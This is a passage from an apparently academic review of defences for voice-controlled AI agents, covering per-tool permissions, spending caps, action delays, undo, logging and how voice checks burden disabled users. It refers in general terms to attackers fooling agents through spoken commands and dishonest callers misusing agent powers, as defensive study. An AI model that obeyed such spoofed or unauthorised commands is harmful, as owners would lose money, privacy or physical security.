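### Limiting what speech can do

An attacker who gets past every check can still do only what the assistant can do. Even a perfect speaker check does not establish whether the speaker has the authority to give a command, a question that Wang and colleagues raise. For example, a child's voice can be genuine and correctly recognised even though the child has no authority to book a holiday.

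The most direct response is to give each tool its own permission. An owner might let the assistant read a calendar but not send email, or let guests control the lights but not the locks. In the best test of this idea, Li, Chen and Wei found that narrower database access protected private data from dishonest callers but didn't stop them from misusing the powers the agents still had. Narrow permissions therefore reduce the damage but don't make an agent hard to fool.

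The software that carries out the action should enforce the permission, because the attacker may have fooled the model. The software should also verify who is asking, which the tools in Lin and colleagues' simulated conversations didn't do.

A spending cap needs less testing than most defences, since simple arithmetic gives the worst case:

maximum loss = daily cap × days until the owner notices

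If spending is capped at $50 a day and the owner checks email every three days, an attacker can spend at most $150 before the owner's next check, however good the attack is. A limit on each purchase is weaker because it doesn't cap the total. Under Amazon's $100 rule for skills, an attacker could still place four orders of $90, spending $360. It is unclear whether owners would accept a cap low enough to matter now that they can book flights and hotels by voice.

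A delay before the agent acts gives the owner time to react. Xu and colleagues distinguish the moment when speech seems to have stopped from the moment when the system has enough evidence to act, and they note that keeping the two separate makes a premature action easier to retract. A ten-minute wait would hardly inconvenience a customer placing a shopping order, but even one minute would be too long for someone standing in the rain waiting for the front door to unlock.

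Undo works for orders and calendar entries but not for an overheard private conversation. It also requires the system to know what happened. Xu and colleagues use the term "agency closure" for a full sequence in which the agent carries out an authorised action, checks that the outside world changed as intended, repairs any mismatch and tells the user the result. They find that developers are adding abilities to voice agents faster than anyone is observing what the complete systems do. Alexa+ customers have to take any problem with a third-party booking to the company concerned, so whether they can undo the booking may depend on that company's terms.

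Logs can't prevent attacks, but they help an owner or investigator reconstruct what happened, including whether a command came from a person, a television or a less common source.

Apart from the test with dishonest callers, support for these limits comes mostly from reasoning and from expert judgements such as those of Nassi and colleagues. Wang and colleagues list containment and recovery among the unsolved problems. They also point out that some agents switch between the device and the cloud, and that the rules must still apply after the switch. A lock that requires a PIN online should still require one when the internet connection fails and a smaller model on the device takes over.

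### People who depend on voice

The main objection to all these limits is that they remove the reason for having a voice assistant. A rule that requires a tap on a phone is an inconvenience for most people, who may have to dry their hands first, but it could make the action impossible for somebody who can't use their hands or see a screen.

Voice checks can also wrongly reject disabled people. Somebody whose speech changes with tiredness or illness may not match their own profile, and a recogniser that mishears their code could lock it after three attempts. Liveness detection has a more basic problem with people who talk through a speech synthesiser, because their real voice comes from a loudspeaker. These are predictions based on how the checks work. The published error rates for Void and VAuth are averages, so they give little information about the people for whom a refusal would matter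 most.

The usual reply is that the check should match the consequences of the action. Lights, music and timers need no check, a small purchase might need a recognised voice, and only actions that are expensive or hard to reverse need a second channel. Amazon's rules already roughly follow this approach, with stricter requirements for cars than for coffee. Besides a phone screen, the second channel could be a large button beside the bed, a wearable sensor or approval by a relative, all of which are separate from the microphone. However, requiring a relative's approval would give them some control over when another adult can open their own front door.

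Grading actions by risk works less well when the riskiest action is also the most valuable. A person who can't get out of bed may need to unlock the door for a carer every morning, and a ban on unlocking by voice would remove the function they bought the assistant for. It could help to have the lock accept a spoken command only between 8:00 and 8:30 on the days the carer visits, and notify a relative each time it opens. An attacker could still open the door by voice, but only during that half-hour.
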